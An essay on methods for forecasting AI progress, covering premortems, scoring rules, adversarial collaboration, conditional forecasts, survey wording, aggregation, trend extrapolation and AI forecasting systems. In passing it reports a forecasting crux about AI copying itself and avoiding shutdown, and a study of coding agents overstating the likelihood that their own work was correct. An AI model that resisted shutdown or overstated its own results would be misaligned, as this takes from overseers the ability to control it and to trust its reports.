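Imagining outcomes in detail can raise the probability a panel gives an unlikely one, even after the total is corrected to 100%. Suppose a panel gives four possible outcomes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. After imagining each one in detail, it revises them to 50%, 45%, 35% and 30%, which add up to 160%. Dividing each by 1.6 brings the total back to 100%, but the least likely outcome is now at 19%, almost twice its original probability. The panel may have remembered something important about that outcome, or it may just have a more vivid picture of it.

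This bias would have raised AI forecasts that were too low, but that is a poor reason to rely on it. The same exercise would have made forecasters even more worried about AI propaganda, which Daniel Kokotajlo already overestimated in 2021.

### When does a higher forecast help?

Suppose a panel forecasts 100 unlikely outcomes and gives each a 5% chance. A premortem then leads it to raise each forecast to 15%. The table shows the average scores before and after the premortem, depending on how many of the outcomes happen. Lower is better for both scores.

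| Outcomes that happen | Brier score at 5% | Brier score at 15% | Log score at 5% (bits) | Log score at 15% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.1825 | 0.1625 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

If a premortem raises a panel's forecast from 5% to 15% on each of 100 outcomes, it improves the panel's Brier score when more than ten of them happen and worsens it when fewer do. The break-even point is ten because the Brier score is better when the forecast is closer to the share of outcomes that happen, and 5% and 15% are equally far from 10%. The log score penalizes very low forecasts more heavily when the outcome happens, so its break-even point is slightly lower, at about nine outcomes.

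Under the 10% rule, the panel has 5, 10 or 20 misses before the premortem and none after it, even in the case where its forecasts got worse. Any forecaster can avoid misses by never giving a probability below 10%, so fewer misses are evidence of better forecasting only if a proper score improves too.

A good premortem would raise some forecasts and leave the others alone. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 outcomes a 5% chance, five of them will happen, and a premortem leads the panel to raise 20 of its forecasts to 15%. If all five are among those 20, the Brier score improves from 0.0475 to 0.0415. If the panel picked the 20 at random, one of the five would typically be among them, and the score would worsen to 0.0495. The method's value therefore depends on whether people find better explanations for things that will happen than for things that won't, and counting their reasons does not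 test this.

In the XPT, raising every low forecast would have improved scores on AI benchmarks but worsened them on the many unlikely events that never happened. To avoid that, participants would have had to know which subject to raise their forecasts on.

An average over a mixed set of questions can also hide an improvement. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. Forecasting 50% for the first group and 5% for the second gives an average Brier score of about 0.149. Predicting the second group perfectly would lower the score only to 0.125. The paper recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Scoring unlikely outcomes separately would also help when evaluating premortems.

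### Assigned and sincere opponents

A group can appoint one person to argue against its forecast instead of asking everyone to imagine failure. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments, a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. Most forecasting groups already hear some criticism, so the gain for them may be smaller.

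Assigned devil's advocates may be easy to dismiss because they are only playing a part. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared them with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. If this carries over to forecasting, a panel of sceptics would do better to recruit someone who expects rapid progress than to ask a sceptic to pretend.

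People can also argue against themselves. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, participants who read research on the death penalty were less biased when asked to consider how they would have judged a study if it had reached the opposite result. Telling them to be fair did not reduce their bias. Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs think a similar exercise, explaining how things that did not happen could have happened, may reduce hindsight bias in at least some cases, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2012). For forecasts, imagining both outcomes should offset some of the bias of imagining only one.

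*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested assigned opposition with AI systems as the opponents. People judged factual claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI systems argued opposite sides. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. But these claims already had correct answers that a debater could support with evidence, whereas nobody in 2022 could have cited the result of the 2025 Olympiad.

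Further discussion among the judges may raise their confidence without improving their accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that when several people discussed a question after a debate, their average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, while their accuracy was essentially unchanged (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

The debates seemed to help most when judges had started out wrong, though those judges also had more room to improve. Their accuracy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points in most of the formats tested, but they still ended up right less than half the time, and none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

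### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded XPT participants for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants wrote millions of words over several months, but Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that their beliefs hardly converged, which he finds puzzling.

The institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the questions that would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in spring 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*,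 questions whose answers would change their minds.

At the start of the debate, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate was only partly responsible for the small drop among the worried participants. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

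Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they failed to agree. The sceptics and the worried participants both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

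A crux is useful in proportion to how far its answer is expected to move someone's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower the person's forecast to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average has to equal the starting point, and it does:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

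One of the best cruxes due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A demonstration would persuade many sceptics more than a theoretical argument would, and years without a demonstration would reassure the worried participants. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

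The collaboration did little to change minds, but that does not mean it failed to improve forecasts, because the more accurate side would have made its forecasts worse by moving toward the other. Nobody knows yet which side that is, and most of the shorter-term questions will resolve in 2030. The project's most useful product may be this dated list of questions, since both sides have committed to probabilities that others can score.

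For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, which fits the concern that forecasters copy each other. Rosenberg and colleagues think the question was informative mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence, though they acknowledge that social pressure could also play a part.

### Forecasts that suppose an unlikely step

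A group can take an implausible possibility seriously, without agreeing that it is likely, by supposing that it has occurred and forecasting what would follow. This shows whether someone gives a later outcome a low probability because they doubt that the supposed event will happen or because they doubt that it would lead to that outcome.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. The median expert gave such an acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

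The participants then had to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Most of the disagreement had evidently been about whether AI would reach that level. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's beliefs, they gave AI at most a 44% chance of reaching it, because any higher chance multiplied by 18% would exceed their original 8%.

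Superforecasters and experts disagreed about how faster AI progress would affect society. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts when asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. METR rightly calls these results only suggestive, since there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

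Conditional forecasts could also help when forecasts go stale. Suppose a panel gives an outcome a 2% chance because it gives an earlier step a 4% chance and thinks the outcome would have a 50% chance after that step. If the panel records both numbers, readers can switch to 50% as soon as the step occurs, even if nobody on the panel updates the forecast. For example, Metaculus users could have forecast how soon AI would solve a Millennium problem after scoring 90% on FrontierMath.

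The bias from imagining an event could still inflate such forecasts, but there is a way to check for it. Suppose a panel gives an outcome 8% overall and an earlier step 40%. It then says the outcome has an 18% chance with the step and a 6% chance without it. Those last three numbers imply an overall forecast of

0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 6% = 10.8%.

So either the 8% was too low, or assuming the step had happened made the outcome seem too likely. The inconsistency does not show which, but it gives the panel a reason to review its estimates.

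LEAP now uses conditional forecasts with a much larger panel. In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's population by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

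Readers can score only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs. Even the experts' forecasts for 2026, $25 billion and $31 billion, depend on what AI can do by 2030, so readers won't know for years which one to check.

### Tests on questions with known answers

There appears to be no direct test of whether premortems improve people's forecasts about AI. Such a test would randomly assign some members of a panel to do a premortem, ask everyone the same AI questions and score the answers. The questions would need to cover areas where progress was slow as well as fast, so that optimism isn't mistaken for insight. The closest studies use language models as the forecasters, mostly on subjects other than AI.

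In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used 38 different prompts to give four models 100 questions on subjects such as elections, weather and the economy. The answers were all known by the end of 2024. A combined prompt included a premortem that asked the model to imagine both that the event had happened and that it had not, and to explain each outcome. The table compares three of the prompts with a plain request for a forecast.

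| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Imagining different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 |

None of these improvements was statistically significant. The margin of error for the premortem runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003, so it may have a modest benefit. But in a second round, a prompt that combined the premortem with scenario analysis did slightly worse than the plain request. Some elaborate prompts were clearly harmful. For example, telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened their score by 0.03.

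The study provides little evidence about implausible outcomes because the models' forecasts clustered around 50%. The premortem also made the models slightly more confident on average, moving their forecasts further from 50%, whereas it reduces confidence in people. A language model doesn't risk offending a manager, so it has less need for an exercise that makes dissent acceptable. A premortem might therefore help people even if it doesn't help a model.

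Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models could say in advance what a forecast would depend on. Their prompts included a premortem and a devil's advocate. They compared the models' answers with the points on which repeated forecasts of the same event actually disagreed, using 15 Metaculus questions and 59 basketball games. The overlap was smaller than if they had shuffled the two lists at random. On the Metaculus questions, the models predicting these points had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts, which may explain part of the failure. On the basketball games, they had the same scouting reports as the forecasting models and still did badly. The researchers did not score the forecasts for accuracy, but their result suggests that a short list of imagined reasons may leave out the important one.

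Models seem to benefit more from real differences of opinion than from copies of the same opinion, much as Nemeth found with people. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of different language models shared their forecasts and revised them once, which improved their log score by about 4%. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve.

The clearest improvement from looking for failure was in AI agents that predicted whether their own programming work was correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that these agents were badly overconfident, but less so when told to search for bugs before giving a probability. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model, at roughly twice the cost.

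Some of that gain could have come from lowering every estimate, just as a panel can eliminate its misses by raising every low forecast. A better test of insight is whether an agent gives higher probabilities to the work that succeeds. On a measure of this where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, searching for bugs improved the Claude model's score from 0.55 to 0.64. The GPT model stayed at about 0.55 and mostly just became less confident.

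## Do better questions, aggregation and trend extrapolation reduce misses?

Each of these methods corrects a particular kind of error. Careful question wording stops people from overlooking possibilities. Short training courses, teamwork and averaging all made forecasts more accurate in geopolitical tournaments. But averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and most of the large misses about AI's abilities were in the same direction. Extending a trend can avoid a shared error, though the forecast depends heavily on where the trend starts.

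### What people leave out

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full diagram, and others a version missing three branches.

| Cause | Full diagram | Shortened diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
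| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | Not shown |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

People who saw the diagram with three causes removed should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", raising it to 47%. They raised it only to 14% and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Experienced car mechanics also neglected the missing causes.

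Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with *support theory*. On their account, people judge a description of an event, and the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how someone describes it. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description A, the judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

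Splitting a description into parts usually brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together seem likelier than the whole. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the chance that a random American death was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%, but when other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. Listing unnatural causes separately also raised the total, from 32% to 53%, but the true figure was about 8%. A more detailed list therefore makes people judge the listed possibilities likelier, even when their estimates are already too high.

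### Three scenarios and no fourth option

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Participants could not choose "none of these".

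Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the institute's report, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and put the chance of such abilities by 2030 well below 0.1%. Anyone with that view could only choose "slow". One of the report's writers replied that the question asked which scenario matched *best*, so "slow" also covered anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

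The reply is logically correct, but the car experiment suggests that people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody describes. LEAP did not give its participants even a catch-all option like the experiment's "all other problems" branch. The missing possibilities lie at both ends of the scale, so the omission could have made the forecasts too high or too low. The institute could measure the effect by offering a fourth option to a random half of the panel.

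A single scale also works poorly when progress is uneven. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. By the autumn of 2026, AI was already doing better than that in mathematics, but household robots had made much less progress. Two panelists could agree on these facts and still choose different scenarios.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The same question had another flaw. The institute wanted an answer it could score, so it asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute's report at first called this a 23% chance of rapid progress.

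The blogger titotal shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 86% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

This is her best answer under a rule that penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did. If the rule penalised absolute errors instead, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that result is more likely. More worryingly, if an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, that would imply she gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

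Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave shares of votes and others probabilities, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that a vote can settle the question even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, and that the panel's collective view is more useful than one stubborn member's. It added that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, which titotal accepts. titotal also proposed a sensible compromise, in which the institute would ask for the probability directly and add a separate question about the vote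 that it can score.

The answer format also matters, especially for very small probabilities. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The ESPAI's wording effects, which moved dates by decades, seem small by comparison. With a fixed threshold such as 10%, the same belief can therefore count as a miss in one format but not in another.

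### Asking for views that people keep quiet

One reader defended LEAP's question about the panel for a different reason. Asking people what others will say is an old way to learn opinions they are reluctant to admit.

The simplest such method is anonymity. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. But Delphi combines anonymity with feedback and a second attempt, which may explain the better results. Confidentiality alone did not make the ESPAI's forecasts for mathematics accurate.

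Asking people what they expect of others can also add information. David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers compared US election survey questions that asked voters whom they would vote for and whom they expected to win. In 77 contests where the two questions pointed to different winners, voters' expectations were right 60 times and their intentions 17 times. Voters know how their friends and neighbours plan to vote, so each answer about the likely winner draws on more than one person. The method works less well when people misjudge their peers. In Caviola and Saad's survey, for example, the AI experts misjudged their colleagues' views, so using those guesses in place of the experts' own views would have introduced an error.

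The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, uses both kinds of answer. Respondents give their own view and predict how everyone else will answer. They then earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 100 researchers say whether AI will win Olympiad gold by a certain year. Everyone expects 20% to say "yes", but 35% do. With base-2 logarithms, the scores are

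- for "yes", log₂(35/20) = +0.81
- for "no", log₂(65/80) = −0.30.

Another term in the score rewards people for accurately predicting the share of each answer. The scoring favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who privately believes "yes" will usually expect more "yes" answers than a sceptic does, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that if everyone reasons this way and the group is large, telling the truth is each person's best strategy as long as the others do too.

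Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. Among those told that truthful answers would earn a larger donation to charity, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud. But it is less clear which way a forecaster would lie, so a higher forecast could be more honest or simply worse.

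The *surprisingly popular* rule uses the same responses to pick whichever answer is more common than people predicted. In the example, it would pick "yes" even though 65% said "no". The reasoning is that a minority may know something the majority doesn't, and that its members often know they are a minority. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested the rule on 490 questions, on subjects including US state capitals, the prices of artworks and photographs of skin lesions. The rule made 21% fewer mistakes than majority voting.

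Those questions had answers that somebody could already know. In a forecast, the minority may have better information or only an unusual opinion, and the rule cannot distinguish between these. Applying the same logic to Caviola and Saad's survey would raise the AI experts' forecast and lower the professional forecasters', although the two were already far apart. Nobody seems to have tested either of Prelec's methods on AI milestones with known outcomes.

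### Training, teams and averages

The best experiments on making forecasters more accurate come from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed in a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, mostly on geopolitical questions, and randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, among other things. Working in teams had a larger effect. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project's combined forecasts, which included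 its statistical methods, beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

These are large gains for cheap methods, but the XPT's superforecasters already had the experience, worked in groups and had their forecasts pooled, and they still gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. A formula for the error of an average shows why pooling did not help more. If each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

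σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With a correlation of 0.6 between forecasters' errors, averaging 100 forecasts lowers the variance only to 60.4% of one person's, and averaging a million could not lower it below 60%. Any bias that all the forecasters share adds further error.

Adding weak forecasters can make a group's forecast less accurate. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the average forecast of the ten best AI systems came within 0.26 points per question of a team of human professionals, while the average of all 274 systems was 12.08 points behind.

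### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

The Good Judgment researchers also improved their pooled forecasts by *extremizing*, which means moving an average further from 50%. One common formula replaces a probability p with

p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a],

where a is greater than 1. On the logit scale, which replaces p with ln(p/(1 − p)), this simply multiplies the forecast by a.

Extremizing works when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, and each finds one independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all five clues should say about 99%, because each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. If all five had read the same clue, 70% would be right and a more extreme forecast would be overconfident.

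Extremizing can make a forecast worse when forecasters share an error. Squaring the odds (a = 2) would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold to 0.06%. Because AI won gold, this would have doubled their log penalty from 5.4 bits to 10.8. Had AI failed to win, it would have reduced the penalty by only about 0.03 bits. Squaring the odds would therefore improve the average score only if AI won in fewer than about one in 165 such cases.

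The formula can also make forecasts less extreme. With a = 0.5, the same forecast would have risen to 13%, but the low forecasts for events that never happened would have risen as well. Analysts normally choose a from a record of similar questions, and a value that suits geopolitics may be quite wrong for AI. The XPT has only four resolved AI questions, far too few to choose a better value.

### Extrapolating FrontierMath

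A trend can correct a shared error because it doesn't depend on what the forecasters find believable, but they have to read it on the right scale. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating the first rise more like one from 10% to 12%.

Scores also have a ceiling, and the logit scale allows for both ends. On it, a rise from 2% to 4% counts the same as one from 96% to 98%, and S-shaped growth becomes a straight line. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 40.7% at the end of 2025:

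- ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89
- ln(0.407/0.593) = −0.38.

The gain is about 3.5 in a year. Nine more months at that rate would add 2.64, bringing the value to 2.26, which converts back to 91%. A straight line through the raw scores gives 70%. Todd reports that the actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

Most of the logit scale's apparent success here comes from the choice of starting score. OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for o3 in December 2024, so someone forecasting at New Year would not have started from 2%. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. The table repeats the calculation from each starting score.

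| Score at the start of 2025 | Logit forecast for September 2026 | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 91% | 70% |
| 18.7%, o3 as tested by Epoch AI | 61% | 57% |
| 24%, o3 as reported by OpenAI | 55% | 53% |

The two scales give nearly the same forecast from either of o3's scores, and both forecasts are more than 30 points too low. Progress was much faster in 2026 than from o3 to the end of 2025, so anyone who extrapolated the most recent trend would have missed the result.

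The scores also come from different tests. OpenAI ran o3 itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models write ten times as much before they had to answer, which may have raised the year-end score.

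The largest change came on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of the problems because they contained errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Todd does not say which version his 94% figure comes from, but by September it was probably the new one. A model can solve a faulty problem and still get no credit, so part of the jump from 40.7% may come from the corrections.

If a fifth of the old problems were impossible to get right, the old scores of 2% and 40.7% would be 2.5% and 51% of the remaining problems, and the logit forecast would be 94%, the reported figure. But there is no evidence that a fifth is the right share. Anyone who already knows the answer can choose a scale, a starting point and an assumption about errors that produce it, so a curve picked afterwards is weak evidence for the method.

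The same rule does badly on MATH. The best score rose from about 7% to 50.3% by June 2022, and another year of equal progress on the logit scale would have taken it to 93% by June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%, and Jacob Steinhardt's own judgement was much closer. A forecaster who extends a line from a sudden jump assumes that another jump will follow.

Forecasts should therefore include extrapolation, as the strong results of simple trend formulas in the XPT also suggest, but they should not rely on a single curve. A fair test would fix the scale, starting date and ceiling in advance, apply them to every benchmark on a list and compare the results with people's forecasts. Meanwhile, a forecaster could extrapolate from several reasonable starting points and treat the spread in the results as part of the uncertainty. For FrontierMath, this gives a range of 55% to 91%, which is less precise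 than a single figure but much less likely to be badly wrong.

Extrapolating a trend also predicts only what the trend measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two kinds of estimates of how long a task AI can complete. One converts models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks into METR's time horizons, and the other comes from what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both kinds could be accurate, because real work is messier than a test, but anyone who used the benchmark trend to predict what AI would do in an office would have expected it far too early.

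### AI systems as forecasters

Software can now do much of this work. Alexander explains that an AI forecasting system is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that runs it through a long research process. The system built by the company Cassi, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.

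In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and platforms. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

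Systems described as "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters may still be less accurate. The institute tested whether the superforecasters' lead could be due to chance and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others, but a small real lead would often produce such values. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

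Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to that comparison. It points out that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating account for much of their accuracy. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, and a system that copies the market will look skilled whenever the market is accurate. Good Judgment, which grew out of the research project, sells human forecasts and so has an obvious interest in the result, but these are fair criticisms of the test.

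Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having its best forecasters answer new questions in every round. The table gives figures from Wilson for the average score per question of a team of the ten best AI systems against ten human professionals. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Round | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
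| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The remaining difference between human and AI forecasters is too small to distinguish from luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from a human lead of 4.9 points to an AI lead of 2.4. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals still each outscored every AI system.

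Results from the public Metaculus Cup are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a fairly simple system built on Claude came 33rd among 1,130 people in spring 2026. It also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, so many of the people it beat had barely taken part. More specialised systems did better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer competition in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system, and had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

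### Ordinary questions and unprecedented events

Most of these questions resolve within months and concern events that resemble earlier ones. Good Judgment cites two of ForecastBench's market questions, on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past data is a good guide to both. An AI system that matches superforecasters on such questions does so on a type they were already good at.

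AI forecasters seem to have inherited the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI announced its solution in September. One event can't show that 5% was wrong, but Alexander reports that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year. Claude's 0.05% for the Riemann hypothesis was a far worse forecast. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not accept that AI questions pose a special problem.

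Averaging human and AI forecasts does little to correct a mistake that both make. If both give an outcome a 5% chance, the average is also 5%, and extremizing it with a = 2 lowers the forecast to 0.3%. AI systems learn from what people have written and often consult the same market prices, so their errors are likely to be closely correlated with people's.

Conditional questions could help with unfamiliar situations, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI in about 2025, it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions in late 2026. The institute is also using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure how much that decision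 changed the chances of each result. Real events can't be replayed this way, and skill at a game with fixed rules may not carry over to events that have never happened.

AI systems have a clear advantage in that they can update thousands of forecasts every day at little cost. That would prevent outdated forecasts like those Metaculus users left on the Millennium problems, and it would let platforms ask about many more possible surprises. But a person or system would still have to think of the questions, and if a system forecasts 5% because it misjudges AI's progress, repeating the forecast daily won't make it more accurate.
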